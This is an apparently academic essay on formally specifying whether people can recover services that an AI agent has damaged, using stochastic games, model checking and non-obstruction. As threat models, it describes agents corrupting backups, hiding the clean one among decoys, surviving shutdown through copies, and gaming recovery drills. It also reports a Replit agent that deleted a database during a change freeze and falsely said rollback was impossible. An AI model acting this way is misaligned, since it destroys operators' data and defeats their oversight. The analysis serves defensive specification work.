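An update also ends the guarantee, even if it improves the agent by other measures. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks and used the model checker Storm to check the resulting policies. One task had a safety requirement about fuel reserves. In one of six runs, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but made the policy violate the requirement. A further round, using feedback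 from Storm, fixed the violation.

The remedy there was to check the policy again, and a developer can require a new check before every release. Gross also found that only four of six policies written for two transport jobs completed three jobs with certainty, so the policy should also be checked again when the task changes.

Updates to the agent are less of a problem when the proof relies on a named backup controller instead of the agent's policy. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains a neural controller while running, with a baseline controller ready to take over, and can later return control to the retrained network. Such a guarantee also holds after the agent is shut down if the backup controller keeps running. But the agent must be unable to alter the backup controller or anything that controller needs for the repair, which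 is hard to ensure for a software agent with broad access rights.

A policy may also behave differently during testing than in use, in which case the developer checks the wrong chain. The best safeguard is a guarantee that holds for any policy, as the safe shields of Heck and colleagues provide.

### Breaking things and mending them

Baier and colleagues' definition applies to each error separately and doesn't limit the number of errors. Suppose an agent can run a service slowly, which earns 1 per step and never fails. It can also run the service fast, which earns 6 for one step but is always followed by one step of error and one of repair. If the error and the repair each use 1 unit of a budget of 2, every recovery is certain and within budget. The fast policy earns an average of 2 per step, so the best resilient policy is to break the service repeatedly.

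A skilled repairer can also make damage hard to detect from the data. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a function to rise as time passes, so that a sharp rise indicates a change that rarely reverses, such as a vase breaking. They note that the result depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. If the data come from someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery, vases go from broken to whole, and the function can give broken vases a lower value than whole ones. Rahaman and colleagues therefore collect data with a policy that acts at random, which is unlikely to mend a vase. This makes the measure depend less on one agent's skill, but a random policy explores complex environments poorly.

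The risks also accumulate when each repair can fail permanently. If an agent damages the data service five times, each resulting state has a 0.873 probability of recovery, which meets the 0.85 threshold. But if the outcomes are independent, the data survive all five incidents with probability 0.873⁵, or about 0.51.

A specifier can prevent this by applying the threshold to the whole deployment instead of to each damaged state. To keep the data through five incidents with probability 0.85, each recovery would have to succeed with probability about 0.968. The running budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has the same effect, since risk taken early reduces the risk allowed later. Neither method limits the agent that breaks the service and always repairs it, because that agent never loses anything permanently. Stopping it requires a separate limit on the number of errors or the total repair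 time. If that limit should cover only errors the agent caused, the specifier also needs a baseline for what would have happened without the agent.

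## Recoverable by people, whatever the agent does

After an agent damages a service, the service's operators may not want the repair to depend on that agent's help. Human-policy recoverability depends on what people can achieve under a stated assumption about how the agent will act. The strictest assumption is that the agent may do anything it can.

An operator who distrusts the agent wants to know what happens if people choose well and the agent chooses badly. An MDP can't express this directly, because a single policy makes every choice, the people's as well as the agent's. In the backup example, neither the maximum of 0.99 nor the minimum of 0 describes that case.

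A nested PCTL formula avoids the problem in an example this small. The formula ¬P<1[X P≥0.6[F safe]] is true at the damaged state because some first move leads to a state from which every policy recovers with probability at least 0.6. This works only because the person moves once and the agent then moves once, with no randomness in between. A longer exchange would need another layer of nesting for every turn, each with its own bound, but the requirement is a single bound on the whole recovery.

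### Dividing the choices

A stochastic game specifies who makes each choice. In a turn-based game, which *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* describes as the simplest kind, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Everything else is the same as in an MDP. In the backup example, "service damaged" belongs to the person, while "after Restore" and "after Ask" belong to the agent. A strategy is a policy that covers only one player's states.

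Chen and Lu's probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) extends PCTL to such games by naming a coalition, a set of players who act together. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*, define a version called rPATL, which also covers rewards and costs. If H stands for the people, the formula for recovery is

⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥p[F safe]

and, following the definition that Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, give for PATL, it is true at a state s if and only if

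there is a strategy h for the people such that, for every strategy α of the agent, Pr_s^(α,h)(F safe) ≥ p

The states where this holds form the human winning region against a hostile agent. With a different assumption about the agent, the region changes.

The bound p applies to the recovery as a whole. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies a related logic that bounds each step instead. It can express that a group can always keep at least a 0.8 chance of moving in the right direction. If a recovery takes five such steps and any wrong step makes recovery impossible, the guaranteed chance of overall success is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

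Value iteration finds the value of a state in the game as it does in an MDP, except that the update outside the safe set depends on who chooses:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) if people choose at s

V(s) = minₐ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) if the agent chooses at s

In the backup example, the agent can limit the chance of recovery to 0.6 after Restore by interfering, and to 0 after Ask by doing nothing. Waiting also gives 0. Restore is therefore the person's best choice, but 0.6 is below 0.85, so the damaged service is unrecoverable against a hostile agent.

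PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, does this calculation for large games. The problem is theoretically harder than the MDP version, since it is in NP ∩ co-NP but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The repeated updates still work well in practice. They also produce the best strategies for both sides, which in turn-based games need neither memory nor randomness. Operators could copy the people's strategy into a recovery plan.

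### Three assumptions about the agent

A modeller can fix the agent's policy during the recovery instead of assuming the worst one. The agent may be off, or it may follow a helpful policy, in which it stands aside after Restore and repairs the service after Ask. Once its policy is fixed, the states where the agent acts become chance states, leaving an ordinary MDP in which people make every choice. The value is the maximum over people's policies.

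| Agent during recovery | Restore | Ask | Wait | Best human strategy | Recoverable at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | no |
| Switched off | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | yes |
| Helpful | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | yes |

The hostile row is the right one to use when nobody knows why the agent caused the damage. "Hostile" describes only the agent's actions, because an agent that keeps retrying its original task can wreck a restore as thoroughly as one that is trying to. As with the every-policy reading, the guarantee still holds after any update that gives the agent no new actions.

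Relying on the helpful row requires evidence about how the agent behaves after an accident, and it is hard to claim such evidence just after the agent has done something nobody expected. The 0.99 differs from the own-policy value of 0.873 only because it assumes people respond as well as possible instead of as predicted. The 0.99 also shares the main weakness of the some-policy reading, because deleting the backups leaves it unchanged while the other two values fall to 0.

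The 0.90 suits a plan in which operators first cut the agent off and then repair the service. But the table takes the agent to be off already, and in practice somebody has to switch it off. Suppose that the switch works with probability q, takes no time, and leaves a hostile agent running if it fails. Restore is the best choice either way, so the value is

0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q

which reaches 0.85 only if q is at least 5/6. The relevant q is the chance of success against an agent that resists, and a routine test on a cooperative agent does not measure that.

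"Off" also has to mean that nothing the agent set up is still acting for it. A copy on another machine with working credentials can still interfere, which brings the value back to 0.60. A program like the one in the subagent argument, which destroys the data unless the agent carries out its repair, brings the value to 0. A modeller who can't rule these out should keep them in the game as the agent's moves, even after the switch has worked.

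### When the order of the quantifiers matters

The formula requires a single human strategy that works against every agent strategy. Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a weaker requirement, that each agent strategy has some human strategy that works against it. This lets people choose their strategy after learning the agent's.

For reachability in a finite turn-based game where both sides see everything, the order in which people and the agent choose their strategies makes no difference. The agent has one strategy that is worst for people whatever they do. In the backup example, the agent interferes after Restore and does nothing after Ask, and people who know this in advance still can't do better than 0.6. Games in which both orders give the same value are called determined.

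The two orders can give different results when the person and the agent move simultaneously. Suppose there are two backups, and at the same moment the person picks one to restore and the agent picks one to corrupt. Neither may randomise. An intact backup restores the service with probability 0.9, and a corrupted one never does. Whichever backup the agent corrupts, the other is intact, so the reversed requirement holds at 0.85. But the agent can corrupt whichever backup the person commits to, so the value in the original order is 0.

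The gap disappears if both sides can randomise. A person who chooses by coin toss succeeds with probability 0.45 whatever the agent does, and the agent can prevent the person from doing better by also tossing a coin. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) relies on this kind of result for a wide range of games with simultaneous moves. Randomising helps only if people actually do it. Following a recovery manual that always names the same backup is a deterministic strategy, and an agent that has read the manual can defeat it.

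Hidden information causes a similar problem even when the players take turns. If the agent corrupted one of the two backups yesterday and the person can't tell which, the person's chance is 0.45. A calculation that assumes full information gives 0.9, because it lets the person's choice depend on which backup is intact. Khakpour and Parker (2022), in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, model a network defender who misses some of the attacker's moves, while the attacker sees all of the defender's. A defence that works in this setting also works against an attacker who sees less. They convert the game into a full-information game that PRISM-games can solve, and prove that, for a certain class of games and properties, the defender's strategy carries over to the original game.

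With simultaneous moves and no deadline, there may also be no best strategy. Here is an example from Zhang and Pang, retold as a recovery. At each step the operator either watches or starts a restore, and the agent either attacks or does nothing. A restore during an attack loses the data. The recovery succeeds if the operator starts a restore while the agent does nothing, or catches an attack while watching. If the operator watches and the agent does nothing, the situation repeats.

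An operator who starts the restore with probability 0.01 at each step recovers with probability at least 0.99. Smaller probabilities do better, but an operator who never starts it can wait forever. The value of the game is therefore 1, although no strategy achieves it. This makes the formula false at a threshold of 1 but doesn't matter at 0.85. The order of the quantifiers matters here too. If the agent attacks with the same probability at every step, and people know that probability, they can recover with certainty by restoring at once if it is zero and watching otherwise. A deadline guarantees that a best strategy exists, but an operator who waits may miss it. At 0.01 per step, an operator facing an idle agent takes 100 steps on average to start the restore.

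### When the probabilities are uncertain too

All of these values depend on estimated probabilities. He and Parker let each probability lie anywhere in an interval and treat the uncertainty as an extra player, nature, which picks the worst values. When the two sides have opposite goals, nature acts as one player with the opponent, so the problem reduces to an ordinary two-player game. They prove that the result is the same whether nature picks its values before or after the players act, so their algorithm can solve nature's problem once per step instead of once for every pair of strategies. They added the method to PRISM-games, and on large benchmarks it performed about as well as the standard method with known probabilities.

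In the backup example, suppose every probability other than 0 and 1 could be wrong by 0.05. The three values drop to 0.55, 0.85 and 0.94. The damaged service still counts as recoverable with the agent off, but with no margin, so it would no longer count if the switch were even slightly unreliable.

Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, add hidden information. If players can remember everything, no algorithm can check every PATL formula in that setting, so they limit the coalition's memory, which makes checking decidable. For small independent errors and a coalition that doesn't randomise, they place the checking problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. They leave open whether the problem is that hard.

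They also show why it matters whether errors in the probabilities are linked. In their example, two companies share a river, and each either treats its wastewater or discharges it. If only one treats, the water improves from normal to high quality with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high for the next step with probability 0.75 − x, where x is unknown but between 0 and 0.25. One company acting alone can guarantee at least a 0.375 probability of high quality after two steps, because an x that hurts one step helps the other. Treating the two errors as independent would lower that guarantee to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

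Their definition also has a quantifier problem. The introduction describes strategies that succeed despite errors in the probabilities, but the formal definition requires only that the formula be true for each possible set of probabilities, so people could need a different strategy for each set, as in the example of the robot with two maps. He and Parker's theorem shows that requiring one strategy for all sets is equivalent to allowing a different one for each in games with full information, random strategies and independent errors. Outside those conditions, a specification meant to guarantee one recovery plan has to explicitly require a single strategy that works for every set.

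### Who counts as people

Who is in the coalition can matter more than any of the probabilities. *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* (Naumov and Ros, 2019) describes a self-driving car that is overtaking another when a truck appears. If the two cars coordinate, the overtaking car accelerates, the other slows down, and the pass succeeds with probability 0.9. If the overtaking car acts alone, accelerating succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0, depending on whether the other car slows down, keeps its speed or accelerates. No action available to the overtaking car guarantees a positive probability of success without the other car's cooperation. Naumov and Ros also prove that enlarging a coalition never weakens what it can guarantee.

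If the coalition is empty, the opponent makes every choice in the backup example, and the value is the every-policy value of 0. If the coalition includes both the person and the agent, the value is the some-policy value of 0.99. The human-policy reading lies between these extremes, and a modeller who needs a higher value can raise it by adding members until the coalition includes everyone whose help is needed. By this method, files that a criminal has encrypted count as recoverable if the coalition includes the criminal.

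Suppose the agent is off and a restore works only if the cloud provider releases an old snapshot. If the provider is outside the coalition, it can refuse, and the value is 0. If it is inside, it always agrees, and the value is 0.9. Neither assumption is realistic for a company that handles requests through a support queue. It is more accurate to treat the provider's response as random, with a probability based on its record or contract. If it releases the snapshot 95% of the time, the value is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which passes, but at 94% the value is 0.846, which fails.

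A sensible rule is to include only people who have agreed to act under the recovery plan and whose access doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent controls an administrator's account, it can make that administrator's moves, so those moves should count as the agent's. The formula also assumes that the members carry out one joint strategy without mistakes, which real teams may not manage.

### Leaving out the agent's moves

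The other way to raise the number is to model a weaker opponent. If the modeller leaves out Interfere, the hostile value rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the damaged service passes. But if the real agent can also delete the backup while the restore is running, the true value is 0.

Removing a move from the agent can never lower the value, as on the every-policy reading. Giving people an extra move can never lower it either, as on the some-policy reading. A careful modeller who is unsure whether a move is available therefore includes it for the agent and leaves it out for people.

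Khakpour and Parker build the attacker's side of the game automatically from a scan of the network, its configuration and a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This makes it harder to drop an inconvenient attack by hand, but the game has no move for a vulnerability missing from the catalogue. For an AI agent, the corresponding method is to list every call its credentials allow, whether or not anyone has seen it make that call. The list would still miss actions made possible by undiscovered flaws.

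The same property improves the agent's incentives. Taking away people's options can never raise the value, so an agent that training penalises for lowering it gains nothing by locking people out, unlike on the every-policy reading. Deleting the backups brings a penalty of 0.60 under the hostile assumption and 0.90 under the "off" assumption.

### If the agent can do almost anything

The opposite complaint is that this reading is far too strict. A capable agent with broad access could counter almost anything people try, so the human winning region would shrink to the safe set. This happens in the backup example, where "service safe" is the only winning state at 0.85 against a hostile agent. With the agent off, the region also includes "service damaged" and "after Restore". If nearly every damaged state fails, the specification no longer distinguishes between degrees of damage.

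Part of this complaint is about the threshold. A damaged service fails it with or without backups, but the value is 0.60 with them and 0 without them. Training that penalises the agent in proportion to the lost value would therefore still discourage it from deleting the backups.

A developer can also learn from a failure what to fix. If the backups have separate credentials that the agent never holds, the agent can't interfere with a restore, and the hostile value becomes 0.90. However well the agent plans, it can use only the moves it has. This is a good reply when the list of moves is close to complete. It is weaker for very capable agents, because they are the most likely to find a move that nobody listed, and for them the low value may be accurate. If so, no recovery plan will help, and the developer has to prevent the damage or withhold the access.

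One could also object that few agents have goals exactly opposed to people's. PRISM-games can give each player its own goal and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. But if the agent neither gains nor loses by interfering or repairing, both hostile and helpful behaviour are consistent with an equilibrium. The tool's usual rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which here means a helpful agent and a value of 0.99, so the optimistic answer comes from that rule. He and Parker point out that when probabilities are uncertain, there may be no equilibrium that holds for all their possible values. The modeller must also know what the agent is trying to achieve, and operators probably don't know this after unexplained damage.

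## Recovery strategies people can find and carry out

A strategy can recover a damaged service in the model and still be useless to the people who need it. It may have hundreds of steps, take years to work out, or depend on facts that nobody on the team knows. The formula for human-policy recoverability doesn't account for these limits, because "there is a strategy" covers every possible way of turning histories into actions.

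Only one part of the formula has to change, which is the set of strategies it ranges over. If K is the set of strategies that people could find and carry out, the value of a state s is

V_K(s) = max_{h ∈ K} min_α Pr_s^(α,h)(F safe)

The agent's strategies α stay unrestricted, since a machine may be able to follow plans that no person could. If the agent is off, its policy is fixed, so there is no minimum over α to take. Shrinking the set K of recovery strategies can lower the value but never raise it, so a state that fails when all recovery strategies are allowed also fails under any restriction.

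### Short lists of rules

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano introduced natural strategies in 2019 to model plans that people can remember and follow. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. At every step, the player takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last rule's condition is always true, so the player always has an action to take.

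*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to games with chance. In its example, a voter has a list of seven rules. One tells her to scan her ballot if she has one and hasn't scanned it yet, another to cancel her vote if its signature fails a check, and the last to do nothing. The conditions in a memoryless list depend only on the present state, while those in a list with recall can also depend on patterns in the history. For example, a coercer's rule may be to punish anyone who received a request to vote and hasn't voted since.

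The size of a list is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. With a size bound k, the recovery formula becomes

⟨⟨H⟩⟩_k P≥p[F safe]

which is true if people have a list of size at most k that recovers the service with probability at least p, whatever the agent does. In the backup example with the agent off, "if the service is damaged, restore; otherwise, do nothing" has size 2 and achieves 0.9.

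The size bound matters when the damage varies. Suppose the agent is off and the service can break in twenty equally likely ways. Each fault has its own error code and its own repair, which works with probability 0.9, and any other repair loses the data. Without the bound, the value is 0.9. A list of size 12 has at most twelve rules, so it can match only twelve codes to their repairs, and its value is 0.9 × 12/20 = 0.54. People need a list of size 19 to reach 0.85.

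If a hostile agent picks the fault instead, a deterministic list of size 12 always fails, because the agent picks a fault that the list doesn't cover. But if the agent always causes the same fault, a list with one rule is enough. The order of the quantifiers therefore matters when the list's size is bounded, even though both sides see everything and take turns. It made no difference in such games without a size bound.

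Deciding whether a good enough list exists is NP-complete for a single recovery requirement, if the list doesn't randomise. Checking a given list is quick, because once people's rules are fixed, only the agent has choices left, and an ordinary model checker can find the agent's worst policy. So a team can write a recovery plan by hand and have a program verify it.

For formulas that combine and negate such requirements, Berthon and colleagues place the problem in Δ₂^P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. In their abstract they call the general problem complete for this class, but they prove only NP-hardness, and in their conclusion they describe the problem as NP-complete. If randomised lists are allowed, their algorithm needs exponential space.

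They also prove that neither logic can replace the other. The new logic can't express that people have some strategy, however large, and the old one can't express that no short list works. Someone writing a specification needs both logics to distinguish damage that is beyond repair from damage that is only too complicated to repair.

### What the actions cost

The size of a list depends only on its conditions, so a short list can still take a lot of work to carry out. "If the database is gone, rebuild it from payment records" is a short rule, but Jacobs reports that the founder of PocketOS spent hours with customers doing roughly that, while the customers did emergency work by hand.

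*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) defines a logic called HumanATL[F] that also accounts for effort. Every action uses up part of the player's budget b, which never refills. In the paper's example, a drone that can't recharge has 5 units of battery. Moving right uses 3 and climbing uses 2, so it can do each once.

HumanATL[F] also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, to model people's uncertain perception and graded judgements. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, and "or" takes the higher. A formula's value is the degree to which the best list within the bounds k and b achieves the goal on its worst run.

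Degrees suit damage that people can only partly repair. PocketOS lost at most the three months of data since its old backup, and a model that allows only "safe" and "lost" can't describe that well. But a degree of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance. Actions in HumanATL[F] have deterministic outcomes, so anyone who needs to specify probabilities, size bounds and budgets together would have to combine it with the logic of Berthon and colleagues, which neither paper does.

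If k and b are fixed in advance, checking a formula takes polynomial time. If they are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for a single requirement and Δ₂^P-complete in general. For lists with recall, polynomial space is enough. Aruta and colleagues also wrote software that returns the simplest list that works, which operators could copy into a recovery manual.

Anyone who uses the software for recovery should check how it counts costs. The definitions limit the total cost of a run, but the software's description suggests that it counts the cost of each rule's action only once, even if the action is repeated. A rule such as "if the restore fails, try again" could then take far more time than the budget allows. By default, the software also accepts a goal only at degree 1, so partial recovery doesn't count.

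### Finding a strategy and following it

Any size bound is somewhat arbitrary. Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, ask why a recipe of 10 symbols should be usable and one of 11 too complex. They look instead at how the effort grows with the size of the system. In their framework, a strategy is a program that reads the player's observations so far and outputs an action. The set K then contains the programs that run within some time limit, for example one that grows polynomially with the size of the system and the length of the history.

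Players can have two kinds of ability to win a family of games. With the first, they have one general program that reads a description of any game in the family and wins it. With the second, called adaptive ability, they may use a different program for each game, as long as every program is fast.

A game based on the satisfiability problem illustrates the difference. An opponent secretly picks one clause from a known list, and the player then sets variables to true or false, trying to satisfy that clause. In a recovery version of the game, a damaged service has many configuration switches and a published list of start-up tests. Each test passes if at least one of three switches is in the position the test requires. On restart, the service runs one test that the operators can't predict, and if that test fails, the data are lost.

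If some setting of the switches passes every test, operators who know that setting are certain to recover the service. They can follow this strategy in minutes, but finding it requires solving a satisfiability problem. Dima and Jamroga prove that, unless P = NP, no general polynomial-time program can win every winnable game. An exponential-time program can, by trying every possibility. But for each winnable game, there is a fast program with the right setting written into it.

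A company can therefore have an easy plan for every kind of damage without being able to find the right one after an accident. Adaptive ability is enough for faults that the team has listed and planned for. People need general ability for damage that nobody foresaw, but even that may not help them, because Dima and Jamroga require only that a winning program exist, not that the players can recognise it.

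Their approach helps little with a single damaged service. They show that in one game with one player, if any winning strategy exists, so does one that runs in linear time, because the size of the game counts as a constant. For families of games, no algorithm can always decide whether a general program exists, even for one player who only has to avoid a bad state. With two players who see different things, the problem is undecidable even for a single game. The framework also has no probabilities, so it can't express a threshold of 0.85.

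### Situations people cannot tell apart

People can't base a choice on a fact they don't know. To model this, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, give each player a relation ∼ between states, where s ∼ s′ means that the player can't tell s from s′. The same actions must be available in both. A memoryless strategy σ is called uniform if

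σ(s) = σ(s′) whenever s ∼ s′

Natural strategies meet this condition automatically if the labels in their conditions are facts that people can observe.

The earlier case of two backups that people can't tell apart shows the effect. Call them A and B, and suppose that the agent is off, each is equally likely to be the corrupt one, and there is time for one attempt. With full information, people restore the clean one, for a value of 0.90. A uniform strategy has to restore A with the same probability q whether A is clean or corrupt, so its value is

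½ × 0.9q + ½ × 0.9(1 − q) = 0.45

whatever q is. The service counts as recoverable at 0.85 with full information but not without it. Moldovan and Abbeel's robot with two maps has the same problem.

Applying this restriction can easily still give the wrong answer. Under the definition used by Belardinelli and colleagues, the formula is true at a state if some uniform strategy succeeds from that state. "Always restore A" is uniform, and it succeeds with probability 0.9 from the state where A is clean. The formula is therefore true there at a threshold of 0.85, even though people have no reason to choose that strategy. Likewise, "Always restore B" makes the formula true at the other state.

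The modeller can get 0.45 only by starting the run before chance settles which backup is clean, or by requiring one strategy to succeed from every state that people can't rule out. Encrypted files need the same care. From any state, there is a short strategy that works, which is to type the correct key. But if the key has 128 random bits and people have one attempt, their chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^128.

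Hidden information also makes verification harder. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that checking is Δ₂^P-complete for memoryless strategies that don't randomise, and they leave the randomised case open. For players who remember everything, the undecidability mentioned earlier arises even with one player. This is a problem for recovery because people learn from failed attempts. A deadline helps because it leaves only finitely many deterministic strategies, which a program can in principle try one by one.

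### When the information comes from the agent

The operators of the two-backup service may have a report that the agent wrote before they switched it off. If the report names the clean backup with probability t and the operators follow it, they recover the service with probability 0.9t.

| What people do | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| Pick a backup at random | 0.45 |
| Follow a report that is always right | 0.90 |
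| Follow a report that is always wrong | 0 |
| Use their own test, which is right 95% of the time | 0.855 |

Following the report is better than guessing only if t is above one half, and it reaches the threshold of 0.85 only if t is at least 17/18, or about 0.944. If people know nothing about t, the most they can guarantee is 0.45, by ignoring the report. So even when the agent is off, what it wrote earlier can determine the result. Operators can avoid this by running their own test, unless it compares the backups with checksums the agent supplied.

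An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. According to Fortune (2025), in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent and had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, though the rollback then worked.

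Both reports rely mainly on Lemkin's posts, and they leave open whether the agent made up the claim that rollback was impossible or didn't know about the option. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups, yet the same article repeats the false claim that the changes couldn't be rolled back.

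Lemkin was in a better position than the operators with two identical backups, because he could try the rollback and see whether it worked, while they have only one attempt. His best strategy was to try it whatever the agent told him, so the agent's false report didn't reduce what he could achieve. The report could do harm only if he believed it, and whether he would depends on how people tend to behave.

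Trying a rollback might have meant losing work, though. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, which warns that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including edits and the AI's conversation context. Someone who believes a rollback will fail has little reason to give those up. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

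### Keeping a route open on paper

As on the some-policy reading, one surviving good strategy is enough to keep the unrestricted value the same, however long or obscure that strategy is. An agent can therefore make recovery much harder for people without lowering that value.

Suppose training penalises an agent for reducing people's best chance of recovery with the agent off, calculated over all possible strategies. The agent could leave the one clean backup among 63 corrupt ones that look just like it. Some strategy still picks the clean one, so the calculated chance stays at 0.9 and the agent receives no penalty. But people who have one attempt and can't tell the backups apart succeed with probability 0.9/64, or about 0.014.

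The agent could also replace a single restore command with twenty repairs, one for each fault. Or it could keep the only record of which backup is clean in its working notes, which would make people depend on its report. It needn't intend to obstruct anyone, since keeping the record there may simply be faster.

The direct reply is to use V_K in the penalty. With a size bound of 12, the agent that introduces the twenty repairs lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.54 and is penalized for the drop. If strategies must be uniform and the run starts before people could know which backup is clean, an agent that hides the clean backup among 63 others receives a penalty of almost the full 0.9.

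If the agent is modelled as helpful, the shortest plan may be "ask the agent to repair it", so a tight bound on plan size favours plans that depend on the agent. The bound therefore has to be combined with the assumption that the agent is off or hostile.

The measure also depends on which actions and labels the modeller defines. Since it ignores the length of actions, a modeller can combine twenty steps into one action called "recover" and get a list of size 2. This is legitimate if the action is a tested script that people can run and the agent can't alter. The small size is misleading if the agent wrote the script, or if "recover" stands for a week of work by hand. New labels can also make the list misleadingly small. For example, "backup is clean" is a single symbol, but it belongs in a rule only if people can find out whether it is true. For each action and label, a reviewer should ask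 who can perform or check it without the agent.

### What a drill can test

In a recovery drill, a team gets a copy of the damaged service and has to restore it. This tests length, difficulty and missing information together, and it doesn't depend on the modeller's choice of labels.

The drill has to start from realistic damage. At PocketOS, a drill that began by deleting the storage volume in a copy of the system would have shown that this also deleted the newer backups. Restoring a backup while the volume was still there would probably have succeeded without revealing the problem. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, so a team that practised only for the damage it expected the agent to cause might also have missed this case.

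One successful recovery is weak evidence that the chance of recovery meets a threshold such as 0.85. A team whose true chance is just below 0.85 would still succeed in ten independent drills in a row about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20). It takes nineteen successes in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Few companies will run nineteen full drills for every kind of damage, so a size bound and a verified plan remain useful for cases nobody has practised.

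An agent can also make drills unreliable. If it helps during a drill, the team learns only how well it can recover the service with the agent's help. If the agent can tell when a drill is coming, it can make sure the usual recovery route works that day. Even a well-behaved agent can make an old result obsolete by later reorganising the backups. Drills are more informative if they are unannounced, if the agent has no access to them, and if the team repeats them after the agent changes anything the plan relies on. They should also be run without the agent's reports, or sometimes with false ones, to test whether the team can recover the service without trusting what the agent wrote.

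## The recovery policy people would in fact follow

Operators can have a short, well-rehearsed recovery plan and still do something else when the damage happens. In the backup example with the agent off, people could recover the service with probability 0.90 by following the best human strategy, but they would recover it with probability only 0.18 if they behaved as predicted in the set-up.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. Causal power (roughly, being able to change the outcome) and epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough to do so) concern what an overseer could do. Self-control (carrying out what one decides on) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly) concern what an overseer would in fact do. A calculation that uses people's best strategy assumes that the last two conditions are met.

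The own-policy reading avoids that assumption by using a prediction of what people would do, but the prediction depends on what people know. The value of 0.18 is based on a prediction that seven people in ten would ask for a repair even though the agent is off and can't respond. If those seven in ten could see that it was off, and all restored the backup instead, the probability of Restore would be 0.9 and the value 0.81. Telling people that the agent is off could therefore help far more than perfecting the backup, which would raise the value only to 0.20.

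### Training people to recover alone

Suppose the company trains its operators to restore backups themselves. Afterwards they choose Restore with probability 0.8, Ask with probability 0.1 and Wait with probability 0.1, whether or not the agent is running.

| Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Interferes after Restore, does nothing after Ask | 0.12 | 0.48 |
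| Interferes after Restore, repairs after Ask | 0.813 | 0.579 |
| Stands aside after Restore, repairs after Ask | 0.873 | 0.819 |

After the training, people are four times as likely to recover the service with the agent off. But with the helpful agent in the last row, the value falls below the threshold of 0.85, so on the own-policy reading the training has made the damaged service unrecoverable. The training moved 60% of choices from the agent's repair to a restore, which is 0.09 less likely to work, so the value fell by 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054.

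If one person in ten still waits, the helpful agent's value is 0.81 + 0.09a, where a is the probability that people ask it for help. This value reaches 0.85 only if a is at least 4/9. The specification therefore penalises people for learning to manage without the agent. This gives a company that has to meet the specification a reason to cancel the training, and an agent trained to meet it a reason to discourage people from practising.

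0.819 is correct as a forecast, and if the agent is certain to help, the training makes losing the data slightly more likely. But the training lowers the chance of recovering the data by only 0.054 when the agent helps and raises it by 0.54 when the agent is off, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is off exceeds 1 in 11. That chance is probably much higher just after an agent has wrecked a database. The own-policy value can't reflect this because it is calculated for only one agent policy.

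The company could keep the training and still pass the test if it also got people to act sooner. If only 6% wait and the others who would have waited choose Restore, the value with the helpful agent is 0.855.

### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction, which he proposed in 2020, uses a predicted human policy for each goal that people might have. Let pol(g) be the policy people would adopt if their goal were g, and let V_g be how well that goal is served on average. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals G if

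V_g(pol(g), AI on) ≥ V_g(pol(g), AI off) for every g in G

In words, turning the AI on does not make the outcome worse for any listed goal. pol is meant to reflect people's limitations, so the policy pol(g) may be a poor way of achieving g.

Turner illustrates this with a small game. If people leave the AI off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and people have no further say. Whatever it picks, it obstructs people who wanted something else. If it picks pancakes, for example, it obstructs people who would have chosen dogs. An AI with a single fixed policy can serve many different goals only if people can still steer the outcome after turning it on. The test therefore also covers harmful manipulation. Turner's example is a shopper who ends up with blue shoes whatever shoes they originally wanted.

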